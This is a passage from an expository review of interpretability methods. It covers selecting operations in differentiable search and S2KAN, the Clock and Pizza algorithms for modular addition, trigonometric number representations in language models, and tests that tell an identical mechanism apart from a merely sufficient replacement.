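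The trials also had the advantage of more computation, since testing 25 functions for 100 steps each takes 2,500 steps per connection, while each ordinary stage of training took 200. Because the whole network trains around each function, a low error doesn't prove that the function was the right one. Sovrano and colleagues mainly measured prediction error and inspected the recovered formulas only informally.

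### Giving each operation its own switch

Bagrow and Bongard's method, S2KAN, is another parallel one, but it doesn't use a softmax. Each function on a connection has its own gate, which training can open or close independently of the others, so several functions can stay. The list also includes a learned spline for anything that the named functions can't express. The quantity that training minimises is

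½·log(error) + β·k·log(n) / 2n

where n is the number of training examples, k is the expected number of parameters behind open gates, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A named function counts as one parameter and the spline as 15. With 800 examples and β = 1, a named function has to reduce the squared error by about 0.8% to pay for itself, and the spline has to reduce it by about 12%.

They compared S2KAN with ordinary KANs on four sets of measurements. The last column is the share of active curves that a single named function could fit with an R² of at least 0.9999.

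| Data | Method | Test R² | Curves in use | Fitted by one function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing | KAN | 0.911 | 30 | 10.5% |
| | S2KAN | 0.912 | 26 | 22.4% |
| Strength of concrete | KAN | 0.915 | 448 | 0% |
| | S2KAN | 0.894 | 61 | 77.8% |
| Output of a power plant | KAN | 0.932 | 25 | 0% |
| | S2KAN | 0.937 | 16 | 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | KAN | 0.696 | 30 | 0% |
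| | S2KAN | 0.682 | 16 | 19.4% |

In three of the four ordinary KANs, typically none of the curves matched a named function this closely. S2KAN's curves were much easier to match to named functions, usually with little or no loss of accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favours S2KAN, because the functions used for scoring (x, x² and sine) were also on its training list. The scoring standard also matters a great deal, since allowing sums of three functions and an R² of 0.99 raises the ordinary KAN's share for concrete from 0% to 83%.

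S2KAN seems to have avoided the premature pruning that may have spoiled some of Sovrano and colleagues' runs. On these data, it trained for 500 passes (more than 5,000 steps) before the penalty began.

### Why a large weight can mislead

An operation's weight measures its contribution only if all the operations have outputs of similar size. Suppose one operation has a weight of 0.1 and outputs around 100, while another has a weight of 0.9 and outputs around 1. The first contributes about 10 and the second about 0.9. Pruning the operation with the smaller weight would remove about 92% of the total.

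Free constants create the same problem. If each operation has its own multiplier, a weight of 0.1 with a multiplier of 9 gives the same result as a weight of 0.9 with a multiplier of 1, so the weights alone are a poor measure of how much each operation contributes.

The simplest remedy is to normalise the outputs. An experimenter can run sample data through each operation, measure the mean and standard deviation of its output, and from then on subtract that same mean and divide by that same standard deviation. Subtracting the mean matters because an output that always lies between 99 and 101 is large but carries little information.

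Sovrano and colleagues compress large outputs instead, replacing each output z with s·asinh(z/s), where training adjusts s. If s is 1, an output of 100 becomes 5.3 and an output of 1 becomes 0.88. In the example above, the contributions would be 0.53 and 0.79. This makes training more stable, but the candidate operations are then distorted versions of the functions on the list.

Musslick points out that a softmax makes operations compete, which favours those with large gradients, such as the exponential, over those with small ones, such as the logistic function. A variant called fair DARTS gives each operation an independent weight to prevent this. But in Musslick's tests, the original DARTS generally recovered the models better.

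### Why doing nothing often wins

The identity operation, which returns its input unchanged, can get a larger weight than its effect on accuracy justifies. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Architecture Selection in Differentiable NAS*, studied a DARTS image classifier whose 14 connections each offered only the identity and a convolution. The identity had the larger weight on 12 connections. But when they fixed each connection to one operation and trained the rest of the network until it converged, the convolution gave better accuracy on half of them.

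They attribute this to the connections in such a network all refining the same estimate, instead of each computing something new. In one test, they randomly swapped connections in a trained DARTS network, and accuracy fell only from 88% to 81%. Swapping layers in VGG, a conventional image classifier, reduced accuracy from 93% to 10%.

If every connection refines the same estimate, the input to each connection is already a good version of that estimate, because all the earlier operations have contributed to it. A convolution's output is an estimate from a single operation. The best average of two estimates with independent errors gives more weight to the one with the smaller error. If the input's error has a variance of 1 and the convolution's has a variance of 3, the identity should get a weight of 0.75 and the convolution 0.25. The identity gets the larger weight because the earlier operations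 made its input accurate, and it passes that input on unchanged.

Wang and colleagues also found that the identity's lead grew as the network improved, so better training doesn't solve the problem. Language models could easily show the same effect, since many of their layers change the residual stream only slightly.

### Removing each operation to see what it does

Wang and colleagues recommend ignoring the weights and measuring what happens when each operation is missing:

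1. Pick a connection at random.
2. Remove one of its operations, leave everything else in place, and measure accuracy on validation data. Put the operation back and do the same for each of the others.
3. Keep the operation whose removal lowered accuracy most, and discard the rest.
4. Train the network briefly so that it recovers, then move on to another connection.

A more direct test would leave only one operation on the connection at a time and fully retrain the network for each, but that takes much more computation. Removing one operation disturbs the network so little that Wang and colleagues could skip retraining between measurements.

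Choosing operations by the effect of removing them, instead of by their weights, reduced the average test error of the final DARTS networks from 3.00% to 2.61%. For two improved versions of DARTS, the error fell from 2.67% to 2.54% and from 2.66% to 2.56%. Each comparison pruned the same network, so poor selection had caused a good part of the original DARTS error.

Removal has its own weakness when two operations are nearly the same. For inputs between −0.3 and 0.3, x and sin(x) differ by at most 0.0045. Suppose a mixture gives weights of 0.4 to x, 0.4 to sin(x) and 0.2 to x². At x = 0.3, its output is about 0.26. If we remove sin(x) and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, the output becomes 0.23. If we remove x² instead, it becomes 0.30, which is a bigger change. Selection by removal could therefore keep x², even though four-fifths of the mixture's weight was on functions that are nearly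 linear in this range.

Selecting by weight can fail here as well. If x and sin(x) have weights of 0.3 each and x² has 0.4, then x² has the largest weight even though the other two have more combined. Removing one operation at a time and retraining, as in the procedure at the start of this section, should help, because the weight of the removed function can move to the similar one that remains. Researchers can also compare the operations' outputs on recorded data beforehand and treat those that barely differ as one candidate.

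Even then, the data may not determine which of the two is right. At x = 2, x and sin(x) differ by 1.09, so a few larger inputs would distinguish them. Free constants make this harder, since 10·sin(x/10) differs from x by only 0.013 at x = 2. If the part never receives inputs large enough to separate two candidates, it should be described as computing "x or something very close to it on this range". Because of this ambiguity, Sovrano and colleagues don't require an exact match to the original formula.

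### When only the mixture works

A mixture can also perform well when none of its operations does so alone. Suppose the part computes x² + x, the list contains x² and x, and the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Equal weights and an overall multiplier of 2 reproduce the part exactly, but x alone would explain only 79% of the variance in the output, and x² alone 21%. In such cases, an experimenter who reports the mixture's performance and then names the operation with the largest weight has named an operation that doesn't reproduce the part by itself.

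The performance that matters is therefore the pruned network's, measured after the last removal. A penalty on mixtures can narrow the gap between performance before and after pruning by pushing training towards a single operation. Sovrano and colleagues penalise the entropy of the weights, which is 0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one operation has all the weight. If the penalty begins too early, though, it will favour whichever operation happened to learn fastest.

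In the x² + x example, a penalty would force a choice between two wrong answers. Bagrow and Bongard's separate gates suit such cases better because they can keep a sum of operations. A sum of two named functions is still a known operation, but probably nobody understands a sum of ten.

Penalties can cause other failures. One of Bagrow and Bongard's test problems was sin(x²)·cos(x) − 1. With no hidden nodes, S2KAN fitted it almost perfectly. In a larger network that included a multiplication node, S2KAN's median R² over ten random starting points was only 0.80, and the middle half of the results ranged from 0.27 to 0.92. An ordinary KAN of the same shape still fitted the data almost perfectly.

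Such variation is a good reason to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds and count how often each operation survives. On the physics formula I.13.4, curve matching had a mean error of 1,310 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 2,210, so any single run would have been almost meaningless. Trials in the network had a mean error of 0.74 ± 0.39. But agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a choice is right. In DARTS, for example, the identity's advantage comes from the structure of the network and would probably appear with every seed.

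Another check is to include an operation that is certainly wrong. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which DARTS filled networks with identity operations, or even with an operation that outputs random noise. If noise can survive the selection, the survival of a plausible filter is weak evidence for that filter.

### When the right operation is not on the list

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so some operation is selected even if every candidate is wrong. The method should therefore include a way to choose nothing. Musslick's zero operation provides one, as do gates that can all close.

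Bagrow and Bongard's results contain a good example. They asked networks with no hidden nodes to learn 2·sin(x)·cos(y), although such a network can only add a function of x to a function of y. Over the range they used, the best such sum is zero everywhere. In all ten runs, S2KAN closed every gate, which was the right answer. The fidelity score for these networks was 100%, however, because the definition gives full marks to a network with no active curves. (Bagrow and Bongard point this out themselves.)

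Usually the available operations can approximate the missing one well enough to hide the problem. Two other test problems required a logarithm and a square root, and neither function was on the list. S2KAN still reached a median R² above 0.99 on both. In the larger networks, one or two named functions could fit 78–100% of its active curves almost perfectly. By that measure the networks were highly readable, even though they were built from the wrong functions.

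Concrete, for example, gets stronger with age, but the gains become smaller over time. In one S2KAN model of the concrete data, more than half of the predicted increase between day 3 and day 365 came from a linear function of the logarithm of age, followed by a line plus two trigonometric terms. Concrete isn't thought to strengthen in waves, but over the range of the data the terms combine into a smooth curve that flattens out. The curve might not keep rising beyond that range.

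Performance on inputs within the training range can't reveal this kind of substitution, so the experimenter should also test the surviving operations outside that range. If the original part is available, the experimenter can compare its outputs with theirs. If a surviving sum of sines matches the part up to day 365 but differs from it at day 500, it only approximates the part's operation.

A learned option can show that the list is missing an operation. Bagrow and Bongard repeated their sin(x)/x experiment with 1/x removed from S2KAN's list and the spline still available. In three of five runs, one curve was a pure sine and the other was a spline that matched 1/x with an R² above 0.9999. The best alternative they tried, 1/x², reached about 0.998. Someone who didn't know the answer could have identified the missing function by examining the spline. In the other two runs, both curves kept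 a spline component, and the result was harder to read.

This worked partly because the network had the right structure, two curves and a multiplication, and because sine was available for the other curve. An ordinary KAN with the same structure but only splines did not find the two functions in any of five attempts. The penalty on the learned option also has to be reasonable. When Bagrow and Bongard made it 30 times stronger, the two less readable runs lost both splines, and R² fell to about 0.31.

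## Whether a working replacement is the algorithm the network learned

Two procedures can give the same answers but work differently. One program might add up the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop, while another computes n(n + 1)/2. Both return 10 for n = 4, but only the loop computes the running totals 1, 3 and 6 along the way. The two programs also give different answers for inputs their programmers didn't plan for. For n = 2.5, the loop adds 1 and 2 and returns 3, while the formula returns 4.375.

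If the loop were part of a network, a frozen swap that replaced it with the formula would work perfectly when tested on whole numbers. That result would show that the formula can do the loop's job on those inputs (sufficiency), but not that the loop reaches its outputs by the same steps (identity).

The best argument for accepting a working replacement as evidence is that few other tests are as demanding. A description like "this head tracks the subject" is vague enough to fit almost any observation. A program has to return a definite value for every input, including inputs its author never considered, and anyone can run it to see whether it fails. Most wrong guesses do fail, as the mismatched programs did when Hayes and colleagues put them into attention heads. If a wrong operation would rarely pass, one that passes is probably close to what the network learned.

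Usually nobody knows how many wrong operations would also pass a replacement test. Fu and colleagues' retinal pipeline nearly matched a U-Net, though the U-Net may never have used the same steps, and the formulas for the Lorenz system outperformed the network they came from. Modular addition is the best task for studying this problem because researchers know two good algorithms for it and have found both in trained networks.

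### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and learned to add nearly all the others correctly.

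By studying the weights and the network's internal values, they arrived at this algorithm:

1. Turn each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k determines how far round the circle each step goes.
2. Combine the points for a and b into the point for a + b, using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
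3. Give every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c is right.
4. Add up the scores from five circles with different values of k.

One circle isn't enough because some wrong answers score nearly as well on it as the right one, but only the right answer scores well on all five circles. For example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 on the circle with k = 14, because eight steps of 14 come to 112, just short of a full turn. The same answer scores −0.99 on the circle with k = 35.

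Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues tested it by replacing parts of the network with its formulas while keeping the weights fixed. The network has a layer of 512 neurons between its attention heads and its output. For 433 of these neurons, a short formula explained more than 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Each formula contains sines and cosines of a and b at one frequency, with at most two multiplied together. The table shows the loss after this replacement and after three stricter ones.

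| Version | Loss, in units of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|
| Original network | 2.41 |
| 433 neurons replaced by their formulas | 2.48 |
| Neurons reduced to the terms cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) | 0.55 |
| Neuron outputs reduced to the ten directions that the algorithm uses | 1.19 |
| Final scores replaced by a weighted sum of the five cosine waves | 0.47 |

Removing only the ten directions raised the loss to 5.27. Random guessing would give 4.73, so the network depends completely on these directions.

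The second and third rows test different claims. The full formulas describe what the neurons do, including terms that don't help with addition, and replacing the neurons with them raised the loss by 3%. The reduced version keeps only the terms the algorithm needs, and it lowered the loss by 77%. Nanda and colleagues take the improvement as confirmation that these terms produce the answer. That seems right, but the improvement also shows that the neurons compute something besides the Clock algorithm, and that the extra terms slightly harm performance.

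The network memorised its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data, then built up the trigonometric algorithm over the next 8,000 while its loss on new questions stayed high. Nanda and colleagues discovered this by repeatedly reducing the network's scores to the terms that the algorithm uses. The loss of this reduced version began to fall well before the whole network's did. For a long stretch, then, the network contained two ways of answering, and a replacement could have worked well on new questions while describing only one of them.

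### A second algorithm with the same answers

Zhong and colleagues trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Their Model B was a standard one-layer transformer. In Model A, they fixed the attention so that it always gave equal weight to both numbers. Both models placed the numbers on circles, but Model A used what they call the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock algorithm.

The method can be illustrated by adding hours on a clock face. The midpoint between 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and the midpoint between 6 and 10 lies in the direction of 8, on the opposite side of the clock. Both pairs add up to 4, because 16 is the same as 4 on a clock, and the midpoint of every pair that adds up to 4 lies on the same line through the centre. To find the sum, the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on. Doubling the direction does this, since 2 and 8 become 4 and 16, which are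 the same hour.

A network can double an angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t and ordinary neurons compute absolute values easily. It doesn't need to multiply the inputs together, as the Clock algorithm does.

The two algorithms give each answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.87 for 1 and 3, 0.5 for 6 and 10, and 0 for opposite hours. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre of the clock, although the sums are different, so a network with a single circle can't add such pairs. Model A uses several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one are closer together on another.

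The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so it never changes which answer has the highest score. If someone replaced Model A's final scores with the Clock formula, every answer would stay the same. The swap would also meet Palumbo and colleagues' component replaceability condition with ε = 0. Accuracy would be perfect on all 3,481 possible questions, but it would be wrong to conclude that Model A uses the Clock algorithm.

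Comparing the scores themselves is more informative. Zhong and colleagues reduced Model A's inputs to one circle at a time and checked how much of the variation in its scores each formula explained. On all three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% and the Clock formula about 75%. The two formulas are so similar that the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variation even if a network followed the Pizza formula exactly. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, the Clock formula might have looked like a good description of a slightly noisy network.

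Zhong and colleagues also found three ways to tell the algorithms apart without fitting either formula:

- They measured how the correct answer's score varies when the difference a − b stays the same, as a fraction of how it varies overall. This was 0.17 in Model A and 0.85 in Model B. A low value points to the Pizza algorithm, whose scores depend heavily on the difference.
- They nudged the internal values for a and b and compared the effects on the output. The effects were 99% alike in Model A and 33% alike in Model B. The Clock algorithm multiplies the two numbers' values together, so the effect of nudging one depends on the other.
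- They kept only one circle. Model A's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while Model B's didn't depend on the difference.

The second of these was hard for Model A to avoid, because its fixed attention treats both numbers almost identically. But Zhong and colleagues also trained many networks with attention somewhere between fixed and normal. Networks with attention closer to normal tended to use the Clock algorithm, and those with attention closer to fixed tended to use the Pizza algorithm, with a fairly sharp boundary between the two. In wider networks, the switch to Clock came closer to normal attention. Some networks may use one algorithm on some circles and the other on the rest.

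Many of the networks used neither algorithm. By a strict standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. Someone who found the Clock algorithm in a single network and assumed that such networks usually add this way would have been badly wrong.

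A formula can be right about what part of a network computes without giving the steps inside it, and this was true of the Pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues ran every possible input and looked at the outputs to confirm that the neurons double the direction. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that this treats the layer of neurons as a black box. Its explanation is that the neurons carry out a kind of numerical integration. Each neuron is tuned to a different angle, and their sum approximates an integral, much as thin strips approximate the area under a curve.

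### Addition in language models

Large language models seem to use similar representations, although nobody designed them to do modular arithmetic. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums correctly, respectively.

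They proposed that each model represents a number a with nine quantities: a itself, and the sine and cosine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a helix because a straight line combined with a circle makes a spiral. The T = 10 circle gives the last digit, and the T = 2 circle gives whether the number is odd or even.

The helix was tested by giving GPT-J a sum whose first number had been changed, replacing the model's internal values for that number with the helix for the original one, and measuring how far the score of the original answer rose. The table compares the helix with the model's actual values and with two alternatives that also have nine adjustable dimensions. Each figure comes from the layer where that replacement worked best.

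| Replacement | a + b | a × 1.5 | Solving x − a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual values | 8.34 | 7.86 | 6.70 |
| Helix | 7.21 | 5.16 | 4.56 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 6.65 | 4.77 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.84 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the actual values and clearly did better than the principal components, even though principal components can pick up any structure in the data. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in a shuffled order, and it had no such effect. On the other two tasks shown, principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J probably represents something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

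Kantamneni and Tegmark then found that in GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the text. The feedforward networks in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. They conclude that all three models use the Clock algorithm.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" concludes that GPT-J represents numbers as a helix and adds two numbers, a and b, with the Clock algorithm. The evidence for the algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the helix. The paper's test replaced the inputs of 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, with formulas and set the other neurons to their average outputs. The model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs to those neurons. But each formula is a sum of waves in a, in b and in a + b, so it already contains the sum. The test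 therefore can't show how the model gets from a and b to a + b, which is the step where the Clock and Pizza algorithms differ.

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they don't know the exact mechanism behind this step. They suspect trigonometric identities but couldn't isolate them in the model. They also say the Clock algorithm may be one of several methods working together. Nikankin and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each carried out by particular neurons. In Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for a + b influenced the answer less than in the other two.

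A test like the one Zhong and colleagues used would help by measuring how strongly the correct answer's score depends on a − b when a + b is fixed. If the dependence were strong, the model would probably be using something closer to the Pizza algorithm. The neuron formulas contain no terms in a − b, so they couldn't reproduce that pattern.

### Curve detectors written by hand

In these studies, researchers fitted constants to the network. The hand-written curve detectors in *Curve Circuits* are stronger evidence in one respect, because nobody copied or fitted their weights. Chris Olah, a co-author, wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, without looking at the weights of InceptionV1. These neurons imitate a part of InceptionV1 that has about 50,000 weights.

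The program could be small because it follows a simple rule at every stage. Detectors for fine stripes feed into detectors for rough lines. Those feed into detectors for clean lines and slight curves, which feed into the final curve detectors. Each detector has positive weights from the simpler detectors that lie along its shape. For example, a detector for the top of a circle responds to a rising line on the left, a flat line in the middle and a falling line on the right. Detectors for other orientations are rotated copies, so understanding one is enough to understand them all.

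The hand-written detectors responded much like the learned ones on artificial images of curves, but they worked less well on colours and textures. Neel Nanda writes in *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, that the team also inserted the hand-written detectors into the network and "(mostly)" recovered its original performance, though he gives no figure. He lists how much performance a better version that included colour could recover as an open question.

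This outcome supports only the claim that combining lines into curves is enough to produce a curve detector, and that the learned weights roughly follow that plan. The learned detectors must do something more, since they work on textured and coloured images where the hand-written ones struggle. Tests using only artificial curves on a plain background could not have revealed this difference.

Building curve detectors from line detectors seems to be common. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found it in a vision transformer, which has a very different design from InceptionV1. The same description therefore fits both networks, even though their layers calculate in different ways.

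### Replacements that fail on new data

The hand-written detectors' failure on textures is an example of a general problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing computer code. They simplified the networks' internal representations, for instance by keeping only the directions with the most variation or by clustering similar values. They compared the simplified and original networks on data similar to the training set and on data that differed from it systematically.

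The simplified networks matched the originals better on familiar data than on new data. On new data, a simplified version sometimes failed where the original did well, and sometimes did better than the original, as the Lorenz formulas did. In both cases, it misrepresents how the original behaves. A replacement that generalises better would be the more dangerous of the two for judging whether the original is safe to use on unfamiliar inputs, because it would make the original look more reliable than it is.

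One cause is that a feature can matter a lot to the output while accounting for little of the variation inside the network. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a small network that learned an easy feature of its input and a hard one. With only two principal components of its internal values, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four were kept. The simplified network would therefore have passed a test that required only the easy feature. The formulas that Tan and colleagues put into Qwen could miss features in the same way, because they received only 32 principal components.

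Testing more examples doesn't fully solve this, since some inputs always remain untested. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for a small circuit that provably behaves like the full network on every input within a certain distance of a given one. For a network that recognises traffic signs, the paper compares some of these circuits with circuits of similar size that were checked only on sampled inputs. In the examples shown, a small deliberate change to the image shifted the sampled circuit's focus to another part of the sign, while the proven circuit's focus barely moved. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the contrast, so the examples don't show how often sampling goes wrong. The proof also covers only inputs close to the given one, and it doesn't show that the circuit produces its outputs in the same way as the network.

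### Is there a single right answer?

So far we have assumed that a network has one algorithm and that the difficulty lies in finding it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) questions this. It examines two ways of explaining a network. Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret it. Others start with a candidate algorithm and search the network for internal values that behave like the algorithm's variables. The paper's experiments found too many explanations at every stage:

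- Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour.
- One circuit could have several interpretations.
- Several algorithms could match the same network.
- One algorithm could match different sets of internal values in the same network.

Replacing a part with a known operation mostly follows the second approach, so an operation that matches successfully may be one of many that would. Sutter and colleagues proved an extreme version of the same problem: any algorithm can be matched to any network if the translation between them is flexible enough.

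Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because two explanations may describe the same process in different detail, as "it sorts the list" and "it repeatedly swaps neighbours that are out of order" do. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that this is true of the Clock and Pizza algorithms, which it describes as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder computation. The Chinese remainder theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 4 is 5. Similarly, each circle in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in every set.

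At this level, Model A and Model B do the same thing, but one level down they combine the two numbers differently and have different weak points. The question of whether a network "really" uses the Clock algorithm is therefore unclear until someone states which intermediate values the claim covers. Model A does add with the help of circles, but a simple measurement refutes the claim that it computes cos(w(a + b)) without any dependence on a − b.

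Other ambiguities matter more because the competing explanations lead to different predictions. If one algorithm fails on inputs that another handles well, anyone who relies on the network needs to know which one it uses.

Researchers are still working on even the simplest cases. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how two-layer networks use sines and cosines to add, and why training produces them. It attributes the choice of frequencies to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which small advantages in the random starting weights determine which frequencies dominate. Two networks with the same design may therefore learn the same algorithm with different frequencies, and formulas with constants fitted to one would then fail in the other.

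*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two networks share an interpretation without first identifying it. This could be useful for replacement tests, because someone who suspects that a network uses a certain algorithm could build a second network that definitely uses it, then estimate whether the two share an interpretation.

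### Tests that can separate identity from sufficiency

A working swap becomes much better evidence if the operation also passes tests that a merely sufficient one would probably fail.

The simplest test is to compare the operation with the original part on inputs outside the range used to fit or choose it. This would reveal, for example, that a sum of sines had been fitted to a part that computes a logarithm. Addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 possible inputs, and two algorithms can agree on all of them, so this test can fail to tell them apart. But researchers can also give the later layers internal values that no input produces, such as a point on the circle halfway between 3 and 4. Zhong and colleagues ran tests of this kind when they slightly changed the internal values and removed all circles but one.

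Another test is whether the replacement makes the same mistakes as the original. GPT-J gets 1,950 of the 10,000 sums wrong, so a formula that always adds correctly would disagree with it on all of those. Matching its accuracy isn't enough either, because two systems that are each right 80.5% of the time may agree on as few as 61% of the questions if they get different ones wrong. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so an operation that predicts the model's exact wrong answers is unlikely to do so by coincidence. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only sums that the model answered correctly in their experiments with replaced internal values, which reduced the noise but discarded the cases that could have provided this evidence.

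The test works only if the original makes mistakes. If it makes none, researchers can damage the original and the replacement in the same way and compare the results. Model A answers every question correctly with all six of its circles, 91.4% with the three main ones, and 32.8% with only one. With one circle left, its errors appear at the differences where the Pizza algorithm predicts them, a pattern the Clock algorithm does not predict.

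Researchers can also compare the network's intermediate values with the algorithm's, and change the network's values to see whether it responds as the algorithm would. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* makes this systematic by replacing internal values in every way that shouldn't affect performance if a given hypothesis about the network is correct. If performance falls, the hypothesis has left out something the network uses.

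Suppose a network adds hours on a single clock face. If it uses the Clock algorithm, only the sum matters once the network has combined the two numbers, so the internal values from 10 + 3 should be interchangeable with those from 6 + 7, which also comes to 1 o'clock. If it uses the Pizza algorithm, replacing the values from 10 + 3 with those from 6 + 7 would leave the answer unchanged but raise the right answer's score from 0.26 to 0.97, because 6 and 7 are neighbours on the clock while 10 and 3 are nearly opposite. An experimenter would therefore have to check the score as well as the answer to see that this network doesn't use the Clock algorithm.

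This test catches operations that reach the right output by a different route, just as n(n + 1)/2 gives the same total as the loop. To run it, researchers must say exactly where they think the network stores each intermediate value. Some methods derive code from the network's intermediate states, not just its outputs. The program MIPS, for example, converts a recurrent network into a finite state machine, a table of internal states and the moves between them, before it writes any code, as Michaud and colleagues explain.

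### Networks compiled from known programs

Nobody knows for certain what a trained network computes, so none of these tests can be checked on trained networks to see whether it accepts wrong algorithms. Networks compiled from known programs make this check possible. A compiler such as Tracr translates a program written in RASP, the family of languages that Huang and colleagues used for decompiling, into the weights of a transformer, which then runs that program by construction.

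Such networks make it possible to measure how often a replacement test is wrong. Suppose an experimenter is given ten networks built to use the Clock algorithm and ten built to use the Pizza algorithm, without being told which are which. If the experimenter accepts the Clock algorithm whenever a swap preserves the answers, they would accept it for all 20 and be wrong about ten. If they also check whether the scores depend on a − b, they should get all 20 right. The same trial could show how many free constants an adapter can have before wrong operations start to pass, or whether a search for formulas finds the true one when a simpler formula fits almost as well.

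The main drawback is that compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones. They often keep each variable in a separate place, and their weights may be whole numbers, which training would not be expected to produce. Failure on a compiled network is a good reason to distrust a method, but a method that works there may still fail on a trained network, where many quantities overlap. Scrambling the way a compiled network stores its values, without changing what it computes, would make the test harder and more realistic. It still wouldn't reproduce other effects of training, such as the extra terms in Nanda and colleagues' neurons, or the memorised answers that their network held alongside the trigonometric algorithm for thousands of passes.
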